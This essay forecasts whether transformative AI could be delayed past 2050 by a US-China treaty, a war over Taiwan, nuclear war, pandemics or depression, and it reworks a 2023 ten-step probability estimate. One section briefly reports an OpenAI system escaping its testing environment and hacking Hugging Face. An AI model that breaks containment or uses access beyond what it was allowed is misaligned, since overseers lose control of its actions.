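Daniel Kokotajlo has published odds for the plans in *AI 2040*. In August, the host of a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A, the verified slowdown with China, from 15% to 18%. He had lowered his estimate for no slowdown from 30% to 20%. Most of the remaining 62% presumably covers smaller slowdowns and attempts to hold back China by force or sabotage. Plan A delays only superintelligence, so the 18% does not add to the chance of no TAI by 2050.

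### The case that a frightening incident would change politics

Kokotajlo changed his odds because an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Around the same time, 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate on it internationally. By Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition. The talks with China, the White House accord and the three bills all followed within five months.

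The forecasters in Aldred's workshop expected this kind of effect. They gave a 30% chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% otherwise. They reasoned that a scare brings into the mainstream proposals that politicians had thought too extreme. But they defined a moderate catastrophe loosely, as a disaster that led a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. They thought there was an 80% chance of one by 2030. A worse disaster would presumably have a larger effect.

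The history of nuclear power offers some evidence that a disaster can turn countries against a technology. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany decided to close its plants after Fukushima. People still cite these accidents decades later, although AI Impacts points out that opponents would cite memorable disasters even if the disasters had changed no one's mind. Chernobyl was a good argument for the safer reactors that engineers wanted, but many people took it as an argument for having none. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments might adopt a much blunter ban than any expert had recommended.

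The workshop's scenario of a lasting pause, "The Pause Perdures", starts with an incident of this kind, in which terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries. The resulting scandal leads to a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and China joins to keep its access to chips. The scenario assumes that China is at least five years behind, but Kokotajlo now puts the American lead at about six months. The cap is also several times higher than the largest training runs of 2026, so it would probably be too high to prevent TAI before 2050.

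### The case that rivalry would prevail

The invention of the atomic bomb frightened governments as much as any AI incident is likely to. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how the bomb briefly made radical ideas respectable, including an international body that would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Under the American version, the Baruch Plan of 1946, the US would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had none, rejected the plan. Researchers conclude that a rival won't accept a deal that locks in the other side's lead. An AI treaty that froze development today would lock in the US lead over China.

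Alarm can also make a race worse. A government that learns an AI can break into protected networks may conclude that the AI is dangerous, that the government needs a better one, or both. The response to the summer's incidents included an alert channel with China and, within two months, tighter chip controls against China.

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett of MIRI, 2026) lists other political obstacles. Economies and armed forces may come to depend on AI, AI companies will lobby against limits and could use their own systems to persuade voters, and great powers may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A war between the US and China could rule out talks. Barnett thinks most of the political obstacles could be reversed, though some only with difficulty, and notes that the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite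 deep distrust.

The technical obstacles worry him more, because several are almost impossible to reverse. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. Controls on training are therefore not enough once a dangerous model exists.

An incident frightening enough to unite the US and China may only happen once AI is so capable that controlling training can no longer stop development. A smaller incident would come in time, but if the summer of 2026 is a guide, governments would respond with audits and hotlines rather than a delay.

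One reply is that the US doesn't need to wait for China. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that he regretted writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the two countries reach a deal. He now thinks that strict domestic rules are easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He also said that Richard Ngo might be partly right in arguing that constant talk of a race with China reinforces that race, when the real point is that nobody wins a race to build something they can't control. Rivalry would be much less of an obstacle if both governments believed that, but so far neither seems to.

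### From a treaty to a delay until 2050

If there is a 20% chance that the US and China agree on binding limits to AI development before TAI arrives, and one in four such agreements would be strict enough to keep AI below the transformative level, the chance of adopting one that strict is 5%. The 20% is slightly above Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A and the workshop's for a transparency treaty, but it has no fixed deadline and allows for growing public concern. Most agreements would slow AI down or make it safer without keeping it below the transformative level, because that is what the companies and most designers of such deals want. The 5% falls to 1.5% if the two probabilities are 10% and 15%, and rises to 10% if they are 30% and one in three.

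An agreement would also have to last until 2050. Assuming roughly even odds of that lowers the central estimate from 5% to 2.5%. Separate national laws that kept AI out of most jobs could add a little to this, but countries that allowed AI would grow faster, and the others would find it hard to keep their restrictions for long.

These figures assume that TAI would otherwise arrive fairly soon. If it would otherwise come in 2045, governments would have nearly two decades to negotiate, and their agreement would need to hold for only about six years. Regulation is therefore most likely to delay TAI past 2050 if TAI is already proving hard to build.

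## War, pandemic and economic collapse as causes of delay

A catastrophe keeps TAI from arriving by 2050 only if it strikes before TAI arrives and delays it until after the end of 2050. The delay needed depends on when TAI would otherwise have arrived, not on when the catastrophe strikes. It is about 20 years if TAI would have arrived in 2030, and about five if it would have arrived in 2045.

A delay can be shorter or longer than the disruption that causes it. If a war halves the pace of AI progress for ten years, it delays transformative AI by five years. If the war also destroys chips and breaks up research teams, the time needed to replace them adds to the delay.

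The number of people a catastrophe kills is a poor guide to how much it would delay AI, though most forecasts of catastrophe count deaths. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet OpenAI released GPT-3 in the first year of the pandemic and ChatGPT in the third. A blockade of Taiwan might kill hardly anyone and still cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

### War over Taiwan

TSMC, the dominant maker of advanced chips, has most of its factories in Taiwan. A war could destroy them, and a blockade could stop chips from leaving the island and materials from reaching it. The loss would affect AI companies quickly. In early 2026, TSMC's chief executive said that AI was short of chips rather than power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which US officials and companies that rely on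 chips worked through a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan. They found that there was generally no good short-term response to the loss of supply.

Estimates of the economic damage from a war over Taiwan are fairly close. A Bloomberg study from June 2026, reported in TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026), estimated that a war between the US and China over the island would shrink world output by more than 8%. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its site Vision of Humanity, puts the loss from a full-scale conflict at $10 trillion and from a blockade at $2.7 trillion.

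Forecasters agree much less on how likely a war is. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that bettors on Manifold, a prediction site, gave an invasion of Taiwan a 22% chance by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, and calls the first figure a bit high. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) asked seven of its members about disasters over the next ten years. One gave a 15% chance of a conflict over Taiwan, while another put a war between the US and China at over 50%.

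Evidence from 2026 mostly favours the lower figures. Improve the News Foundation's *Will there be a cross-strait Taiwan military crisis* (2026) quotes an April assessment that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, also argues that many observers overstate the danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways: CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* reports that experts gave about even odds of a crisis in the strait in 2026, but a crisis need not lead to fighting. However, the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, which surveyed nearly 450 experts in November and December 2025, includes in its summary of the coming decade a conflict over Taiwan that "turns hot and threatens world war".

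Even a constant 15% risk per decade of a war over Taiwan would add up to about 32% by the end of 2050. Such a war is therefore quite likely at some point in the period, but it is much more doubtful that it would delay transformative AI past 2050.

### How long chip production would take to rebuild

Published estimates of the recovery time differ by a factor of nine. The last column of the table assumes that AI progress stops until chip production recovers.

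| Estimate | Recovery time | TAI misses 2050 if otherwise due after |
|---|---|---|
| Other firms catch up with TSMC (cited in *Taiwan war timelines*) | 20 months | Spring 2049 |
| The rest of the world replaces Taiwan's factories (Semiconductor Industry Association) | At least 3 years | End of 2047 |
| Production resumes after a strike on Taiwan's main chip district (Tom's Hardware) | About 3 years | End of 2047 |
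| World output recovers from "early 2000s levels" (cited in *Taiwan war timelines*) | About 15 years | End of 2035 |

The second row comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which in 2021 put the cost at $350 billion. The third row is a Taiwanese researcher's estimate, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*.

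The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about what the world would lose. A rival such as Samsung or Intel might be able to match TSMC's technology in twenty months if the rival's own factories kept running. The 15-year figure is for a case in which Taiwan's engineers and suppliers are gone too, so other countries have to relearn what they knew.

TSMC's history suggests that chipmaking know-how is slow to transfer. According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs a Success*, the company's first American plant, WaferTech, took four years to run normally and still earned profit margins 20–25% lower than TSMC's Taiwanese plants on identical products. WaferTech had help from TSMC's headquarters in peacetime, but after a war the engineers who could give such help might be dead, in hiding or working under Chinese occupation.

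However, chip manufacturing is already spreading beyond Taiwan. The consultancy BCG projected in 2024 that companies would invest $2.3 trillion in chip factories between 2024 and 2032, with 28% of it in the US. TSMC's American investments could reach $250 billion but would shift only about 15% of its production by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs*, so they will not replace Taiwan soon. Still, a war in 2040 would probably do less damage to chip supplies than one in 2028, because more factories and experienced engineers would be outside Taiwan.

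Four to eight years therefore seems a reasonable estimate of how long advanced chip production would take to return to its old volume. Three years is probably too short and 15 too long.

AI progress would not stop completely if new chips stopped arriving for five years. Companies would keep the chips they already had, and researchers would keep improving algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow by 2.4 orders of magnitude over that period, instead of five at the recent pace of tenfold a year. Once chip supplies recovered and growth returned to tenfold a year, the field would be about two and a half years behind. If algorithmic progress stopped as well, it would be five years behind.

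Five years without new chips would push transformative AI (TAI) past 2050 only if it would otherwise have arrived in the second half of the 2040s. Fifteen years without new chips could delay TAI by more than 15 years, because existing chips would wear out and the world's computing power would shrink.

### Whether war would slow AI or speed it up

Governments at war spend on a scale that companies can't match. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that leaders who came to see AI as decisive might start secret projects like the Manhattan Project. They could also take chips that now serve customers and use them for training. If this gave the largest project five times as much computing power, the project would gain 0.7 orders of magnitude at once, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace.

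But money can't buy chips that nobody is making. In the example above, the loss of new chips takes away about half an order of magnitude every year, so after 16 months it would cancel the gain from seizing chips. The two sides might also attack each other's chip factories and data centres. The same post accepts that enough mutual sabotage could significantly delay advanced AI.

Both the US and China would still be able to make some chips. The US would have TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. China's factories are less advanced but would be hard to stop without bombing them. Both countries could therefore continue developing AI, and would have a strong reason to do so. China might even gain from a settlement that avoided war, if the US agreed to loosen export controls or share chipmaking technology.

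A war's effect on AI depends mostly on whether it disrupts chip production. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* concludes that even a prolonged conflict in Iran should not matter much for the growth of AI computing power unless it escalates dramatically. It might reduce investment from the Gulf states and weaken the world economy, but chip factories and data centres would mostly keep running. Such a war could easily speed AI up, because armed forces would buy more of it. A war that destroyed Taiwan's factories would probably speed AI up briefly, then slow it for several years.

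### Nuclear war

The best-documented forecasts of nuclear war come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and experts wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. They counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity died within five years.

In a forecasting tournament, 88 superforecasters gave a median 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2050, and 13 experts on nuclear risk gave a median of 3.4%. Forecasters had little history on which to base these figures, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and even the bombs dropped on Japan fell far short of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. One team noted that different choices of base rate changed the answer at least tenfold.

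A smaller nuclear war could also delay AI. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, eight times the chance they gave a catastrophe by then. The delay would depend on the target. AI developers might hardly be affected by an attack on a remote military base, but they would lose factories or people that are very hard to replace if the target were Taiwan or California.

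AI development is more vulnerable to nuclear war than human survival is. Forecasters in the tournament pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, which would help humanity survive. But nearly all the leading AI companies and advanced chip factories are there. Such a war could start in Europe as well as Asia. In Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts thought that if a nuclear catastrophe happened, the most likely cause was a conflict between Russia and NATO, at 26%. ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, is in the Netherlands, a NATO member.

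### Would a damaged civilisation return to AI within decades?

A nuclear war or pandemic could prevent transformative AI from arriving by 2050 without causing human extinction, since a few thousand survivors on islands would not be building AI by then. Humanity would almost certainly survive either disaster. *The Extinction Tournament* argues that people in bunkers or on remote islands would live through a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated groups. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear extinction by 2050 was about 180 times less likely than nuclear catastrophe.

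AI progress might recover quickly after a catastrophe because researchers would not have to repeat the hardest intellectual work. Research papers and trained models exist in many copies. Running a finished model takes only a few chips, so survivors could use the AI of 2026, or something better, to help them rebuild. Countries that escaped the fighting would still have factories and universities. West Germany and Japan both passed their pre-war output by the mid-1950s, about ten years after bombing had flattened many of their cities.

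Advanced chipmaking could take longer to recover from a major war than West Germany and Japan did after 1945. Those countries had help from an undamaged United States, and they were rebuilding steelworks and railways. Chipmaking depends on specialised suppliers in many countries, and the loss of one can stop the rest. It also needs customers rich enough to pay for the chips. If a war halved the world's output and the economy then grew by 4% a year, output would take about 18 years to return to its pre-war level. At 8%, close to the pace of the post-war recoveries, it would take nine.

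How long a nuclear war would delay AI could depend on whether it caused a nuclear winter. In some models, smoke from burning cities blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Some of the tournament's forecasters believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause this, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody has been able to test the models. If a nuclear winter did follow, survivors would spend the first years finding food, and AI would very likely be delayed by more than 20 years. Without one, a limited war might delay AI by only a few years.

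No industrial civilisation has collapsed worldwide, so there is no close precedent for estimating the delay. After an all-out nuclear war, a delay of ten to thirty years seems more plausible than either a quick recovery or a permanent end to AI development. That would push transformative AI past 2050 if it would otherwise have arrived in the 2040s, and perhaps if it would have arrived in the 2030s.

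### Pandemics

Few deadly pandemics are bad enough to set AI back for years. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 22% chance that, within ten years, a natural pandemic would kill more than a million people in a single year. Individual forecasts ranged from 10% to 30%. The group counted four such pandemics in the past century: the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. None of them would have delayed AI by close to five years.

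In a follow-up survey, participants in the 2022 tournament gave much lower figures for a pandemic that kills more than 10% of humanity. Hadshar, who summarised the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters' median estimates were 1% for a natural pandemic and 0.8% for an engineered one by 2100. If the combined risk is spread evenly over time, a little over a third of it, or about 0.6 percentage points, falls before 2051. The estimate for engineered pandemics may be too low, since the survey predates recent AI models that made expert knowledge of biology much easier to get.

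A long delay would have to come from the collapse of supply chains, government finances and public order, because deaths among researchers would cause little of the delay. Under Cotra's square-root rule for research labour, losing 10% of researchers would slow progress by about 5%, and losing half by about 29%.

Recovery from a pandemic should be faster than from a nuclear war that killed as many people, because factories and power stations would still be standing. COVID-19 led to a chip shortage that lasted about two years, but the largest training runs kept growing. A much deadlier disease might close factories for longer and frighten people away from work even after the danger had passed. To delay AI by 20 years, a pandemic would have to kill so many people that the survivors couldn't run the industry at all.

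### Severe depression

A depression would delay AI by cutting off the money for chips, data centres and researchers. It belongs to the catastrophe scenario only if something other than AI causes it.

Forecasts of economic collapse are the least useful, because most of them estimate deaths. Samotsvety put the chance that a financial crisis would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years at 0.59%. One forecaster in the group put the chance of a financial crisis of any kind at 15%. Another noted that the Great Depression may have raised life expectancy in the US. A similar depression could therefore deprive AI of investment without killing anywhere near a million people in a year.

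Past economic collapses give some idea of how long funding for AI might be scarce. US output took about seven years to return to its 1929 level. Russian output took about a decade and a half to recover from the Soviet collapse, though investment continued in other countries. AI might be delayed for less time than this, because chips and factories survive a depression and firms desperate to cut costs might buy AI that saves labour. Governments could also keep paying for military AI.

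By the same reasoning as for Taiwan, a worldwide depression that stopped the growth in computing power for seven years would delay TAI by about three and a half to seven years. That could push TAI due in the mid-2040s past 2050, but it would hardly matter for TAI due in the 2030s.

### A disaster caused by AI

AI will probably cause a serious accident or attack by the end of 2050. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure.

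Damage on that scale would not delay AI for long. The $100 billion is about a sixth of what technology companies were due to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026. A disaster of this size could delay TAI for decades only if it led governments to restrict AI, and that would be a case of regulatory stabilisation.

A much larger disaster could stop AI development directly, for example by wrecking power grids and data centres or by starting a war. The panel's experts gave a 1% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The lower figure is more relevant because in the rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so TAI would probably have arrived before most of the danger.

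Samotsvety's members disagreed more about AI than about war or natural pandemics. Their estimates of the probability that AI will kill more than a million people in a single year within ten years ranged from 1% to 40%, with an aggregate of about 10%. Some members included wars that AI helps to cause, so adding this figure to the ones for war would count some wars twice.

### How the arrival date changes the risk

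The later TAI would otherwise arrive, the more time a catastrophe has to come first. With a constant annual hazard *c*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is:

P(catastrophe first) = 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

The table uses an illustrative hazard of 0.3% a year and counts from the end of 2026.

| TAI otherwise due at the end of | Years exposed | Delay needed | Chance that a catastrophe comes first |
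|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | Over 20 years | 1.2% |
| 2035 | 9 | Over 15 years | 2.7% |
| 2040 | 14 | Over 10 years | 4.1% |
| 2045 | 19 | Over 5 years | 5.5% |
| 2050 | 24 | Any | 7.0% |

An annual hazard of 0.3% is consistent with the expert forecasts from the 2022 tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 as 20%, or just under 0.3% a year. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' total as 3.85% by 2050, or about 0.14% a year. Using that lower rate would roughly halve every figure in the last column.

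Both groups estimated the probability that a tenth of humanity would die, a threshold that is too high for some rows of the table and too low for others. A war over Taiwan or a deep depression could delay TAI by five years while killing far fewer people, and a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might not delay it by 20. The later TAI is due, the shorter the delay needed to push it past 2050, so the relevant hazard is higher. If the hazard is 0.1% a year for shocks that delay AI by more than 20 years and 0.6% for shocks that delay it by more than five, the chance that a catastrophe keeps TAI from arriving by 2050 is 0.4% for TAI due in 2030 and nearly 11% for TAI due in 2045.

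This is why forecasters with different timelines should disagree about how likely a catastrophe is to delay TAI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who expects AGI around 2050 if it comes this century, should take a war over Taiwan seriously as a cause of delay. Someone who expects TAI by 2030 can almost ignore that risk of delay, even if they think the war is likely.

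The risk of war may rise as transformative AI gets closer, because a country that sees a rival about to build it might attack to prevent it. One Samotsvety forecaster put the chance of a war that kills more than a million people in a year at about 60% if superintelligence arrives within ten years, and about 25% if it doesn't. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected war to become more likely as AI advanced. They gave war a 30% chance of derailing transformative AI by 2043, pandemics 10% and depressions 5%.

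Even for someone who expects TAI soon, a sharp rise in danger just before it arrives would increase the risk of delay past 2050, but only modestly. If the approach of TAI in 2030 brought a one in ten chance of a major war, and one in twenty such wars set AI back by more than 20 years, the chance that TAI does not arrive by 2050 would rise by half a percentage point.

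## A chain of ten conditional probabilities: the 2023 estimate of under 1% by 2043

Few forecasters have quantified technical difficulty, regulation and catastrophe together. The fullest published attempt is still a 2023 paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which gave transformative AI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK.

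The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest that asked how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043. The term meant AI that companies can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. Members of the contest's panel gave probabilities from about 10% to about 45%, the lowest of which was about 25 times the paper's figure of 0.4%.

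This milestone is harder to reach than TAI under the rough definition. A superhuman AI that cost $1,000 an hour would not meet it, even if it transformed science. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they would have given higher odds to AI that doubled world output.

### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions that must all be met for transformative AI to arrive by 2043. They estimated the probability of each condition assuming that all those above it in the table are met.

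| Step | Probability | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Twenty years is short, easier problems are taking longer, and AI scientists have often been overconfident |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | Some skills take real-world practice, which is slow |
| Running AI costs under $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% | Matching a brain may take an enormous amount of computation |
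| Companies invent cheap, good robots and mass-produce them | 60% | Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades and use little energy, and robots are far behind |
| Industry massively expands chip and power production | 46% | Factories and power plants would have to go up far faster than in 2023 |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Governments are more likely to step in as AI gets close |
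| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | A superintelligent but expensive AI might warn people to slow down |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, and AI progress makes war more likely |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | AI progress lowers the risk from natural pandemics but raises it from engineered ones |
| Depression does not derail progress | 95% | There is about a 10% chance of one in 20 years, and half would cause a long enough delay |

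The arithmetic is short:

- Technical and industrial steps: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 1.1%
- Derailment steps: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 38%
- All ten: 1.1% × 38% ≈ 0.4%

The learning step is the least obvious. Thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once, but if each attempt depends on the result of the last, as it might for a self-driving car, the rounds of practice have to happen in sequence. An algorithm invented in 2038 would have at most five years to learn nearly every human job by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that firms very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever the candidate, because dealing with customers, suppliers and staff takes years of practice.

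The requirement that AI match a person for under $25 an hour lowers the total probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵, so matching one brain would take 100,000 to a million of them. At a few dollars an hour for each chip, the price would have to fall by four or five orders of magnitude to reach $25 an hour. Because AI may not work as the brain does, they allowed for requirements anywhere from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second.

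"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" cites the rarity of remote-controlled robots as evidence that robots' hardware is a problem as well as their software. Plenty of people would operate a robot for $1 an hour, yet almost nobody hires them to do it.

### A 62% chance of derailment

If there is a 38% chance of avoiding every derailment, there is a 62% chance that at least one interrupts AI development that was otherwise on course. This is far higher than the previous sections' estimates for lasting regulation and catastrophe suggest.

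Most of the difference comes from timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the deadline. For example, they expected the loss of TSMC's factories to delay AI by a few years, with about even odds of pushing it past 2043 if it was due in the last five or ten years of the period. They accepted that such events would matter much less if AI came early, so the 62% cannot be applied unchanged to a forecast in which transformative AI is due in 2030.

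They gave no figure for 2050. Their version of the estimate for 2100 was 41%, and in the online discussion of the paper they guessed 3% for 2053, "without much thought". A straight line between their figures for 2043 and 2053 gives about 2% by 2050, or a 98% chance that AI meeting the contest's definition will not exist by then.

### Does multiplying ten steps force a low answer?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a combined probability of only 11%. To reach the bottom of the panel's range, the steps would have to average about 79%.

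Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His main example was a Nate Silver forecast that divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages and turned out to be badly wrong. But a defender of the method pointed out that Yudkowsky had only two examples. The other, a forecast about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), can't be scored yet. Two cases are too few to show that the method usually fails, so critics need to identify actual mistakes in the chain.

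One complaint was that the steps are correlated. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but both depend on whether AI research goes well. Each has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, but the true chance of both is 41%. The second 50% should be 82%, the probability of the second step given that the first has succeeded.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities throughout. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed success at the earlier steps. That answers the mathematical objection. It is harder to know whether they really imagined themselves in a world where AI was about to transform everything, and in places they seem not to have done so:

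- If the world has massively expanded chip production, Taiwan probably matters less than it did in 2023. They called this a great criticism and said their odds of derailment might be too high.
- They put the risk of depression at about 0.5% a year, even in a world where AI already does a good deal of the work. A critic noted that past financial crises had not visibly slowed the growth of AI models, and suggested that one depression in ten would derail AI rather than one in two.
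- Strict regulation would also slow work on algorithms and chips. If those steps have succeeded, strict regulation is less likely to have happened.

Correcting these by raising the war step to 85% and the depression step to 99% only increases the total from 0.4% to 0.5%. The larger problems are in the technical steps.

### Substitutes and missing routes

Algorithms and computing power can partly replace each other. One critic of the chain illustrated this with the sum of five random quantities, each as likely to be above average as below. The chance that all five are above average is 1/2⁵, about 3%, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50%. If AI needs a large enough total of good algorithms, cheap chips and money, a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of another.

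Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had averaged over a very wide range of computing requirements, so the possibility of unexpectedly efficient AI already raises their probabilities for cost and chips. The critic partly accepted this. But the algorithm and learning steps remain separate requirements that cheap computing power alone cannot meet.

The same critic objected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the slow progress of self-driving cars several times over, as evidence both that good algorithms are hard to find and that learning is slow, although a lack of computing power would explain it too. Self-driving cars also used less computing power than the brain comparison suggests. They ran on about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but if driving uses 1% of the brain, it should have needed at least 10¹⁸. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that perhaps they should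 change their estimate, though they noted that the cars still coped badly with crowded car parks, heavy snow and unmapped roads.

Another critic noticed that the chain has five steps for events that could delay transformative AI and none for events that could hasten it. He suggested three: an international race, breakthroughs by an AI too expensive for ordinary work, and an investment boom fed by rapid growth. If each has a 5% chance of bringing transformative AI before 2043 when it would otherwise have come too late, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Adding this to the original chain raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, the total is still over 3%.

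The 5% is invented, and it may be too high, since progress in a world decades behind schedule would have to speed up enormously. But the example shows how sensitive a very low estimate is to such assumptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they had not explicitly allowed for such events and that including them was "very reasonable".

### Automated research

The most fundamental objection is that AI could itself help to complete the ten steps, which needn't happen one by one. People learn to do research in about twenty years. An AI that learned the same way but ran ten times as fast would need two, and could then work on algorithms, chips and robots. On this view, the difficulty of automating physical work isn't a separate obstacle, because automated researchers would help to overcome it.

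Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave three replies. First, OpenAI then had about 400 employees, and if AI did half their work, they could do as much as 800 people, which would help but not change everything. Second, even with free labour, researchers would be short of chips for experiments. Third, companies could already hire millions of clever people who do no AI research, but they don't, so AI workers that cost as much as people might not add much. They also argued that if training the first such AI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations, that AI can't help to build the factories needed to train it.

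The last reply is sound but incomplete, because less capable AI can help too. The point about hiring is weaker, because no company can copy its best researcher or have that person work day and night.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of each side. In their replies to critics, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that even a fourfold rise in research productivity might not be path-breaking, because experiments matter as much as labour. By Cotra's square-root rule, four times as much labour doubles the pace of research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance, roughly fits that rule. So they were right that a large gain in labour produces a smaller gain in progress. But they expected AI to need higher levels of ability before growth took off, and this speed-up came 17 years before their deadline, from AI that still fails at much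 ordinary work. Whether it will lead to further speed-ups is still unsettled. They and their main critic agreed that their biggest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself.

### The technical steps in December 2026

**Algorithms (60%).** Since 2023 a mathematician has used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI has become much better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. It is still poor at open-ended research, so the algorithms may not be complete. But with 17 years left until 2043, about 90% now looks more reasonable.

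**Learning (40%).** In mathematics and programming, AI has learned faster than any person could, because it can make thousands of attempts at once and a computer can score them. But this step covers nearly all jobs, including one of the paper's examples, teaching children to swim, where trial and error is unacceptable. Agents that forget their instructions over six days are not obviously close to learning a job as people do. The probability for this step should be higher than it was in 2023, though this is less certain than for the first step.

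**Cost (16%).** The brain comparison has held up worst. A leading model now needs only a few chips to run, rather than 100,000. In the research test by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent spent less than $1,500 over six days to run the model, or about $10 an hour. Reviewers rejected the resulting papers, so the agents did not yet match a good researcher at that price, and harder jobs may take more computation. Chips have also become more expensive to rent. Even so, the price is already in the right range, and the main remaining problem is the quality of the work.

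**Chips and power (46%).** The world's AI computing power is tripling each year, much faster than most people expected in 2023. If training compute grows 4.6-fold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.7-fold a year after that, the largest training run of 2043 will use about 5 × 10³² FLOP. That is a little below the middle, on a log scale, of the range from 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵, so roughly even odds still look defensible. Better algorithms could lower the requirement, but doing most of the world's work takes chips to run the AI as well as to train it.

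### Recomputing the total

The revised probabilities below are illustrations, chosen to show how much each step matters.

| Change to the 2023 figures | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms from 60% to 90% | 0.6% |
| Cost from 16% to 60% | 1.5% |
| Algorithms and cost | 2.2% |
| Algorithms and cost, plus learning from 40% to 80% | 4.5% |
| All three, plus no derailment from 38% to 80% | 9.5% |
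| The same, without the robot step | 16% |

Changing one or two steps leaves the final estimate very low. Someone can accept most of the good news since 2023 and still end up below 10%, which is part of what critics mean when they say that the framework produces its own conclusion.

The revisions also depend on each other. Anyone who raises the probabilities of the technical steps because AI is moving fast should also expect transformative AI to arrive earlier, which leaves more time to recover from a war or a depression. That is the reason for raising the chance of no derailment to 80%, a change that doubles the total probability by itself.

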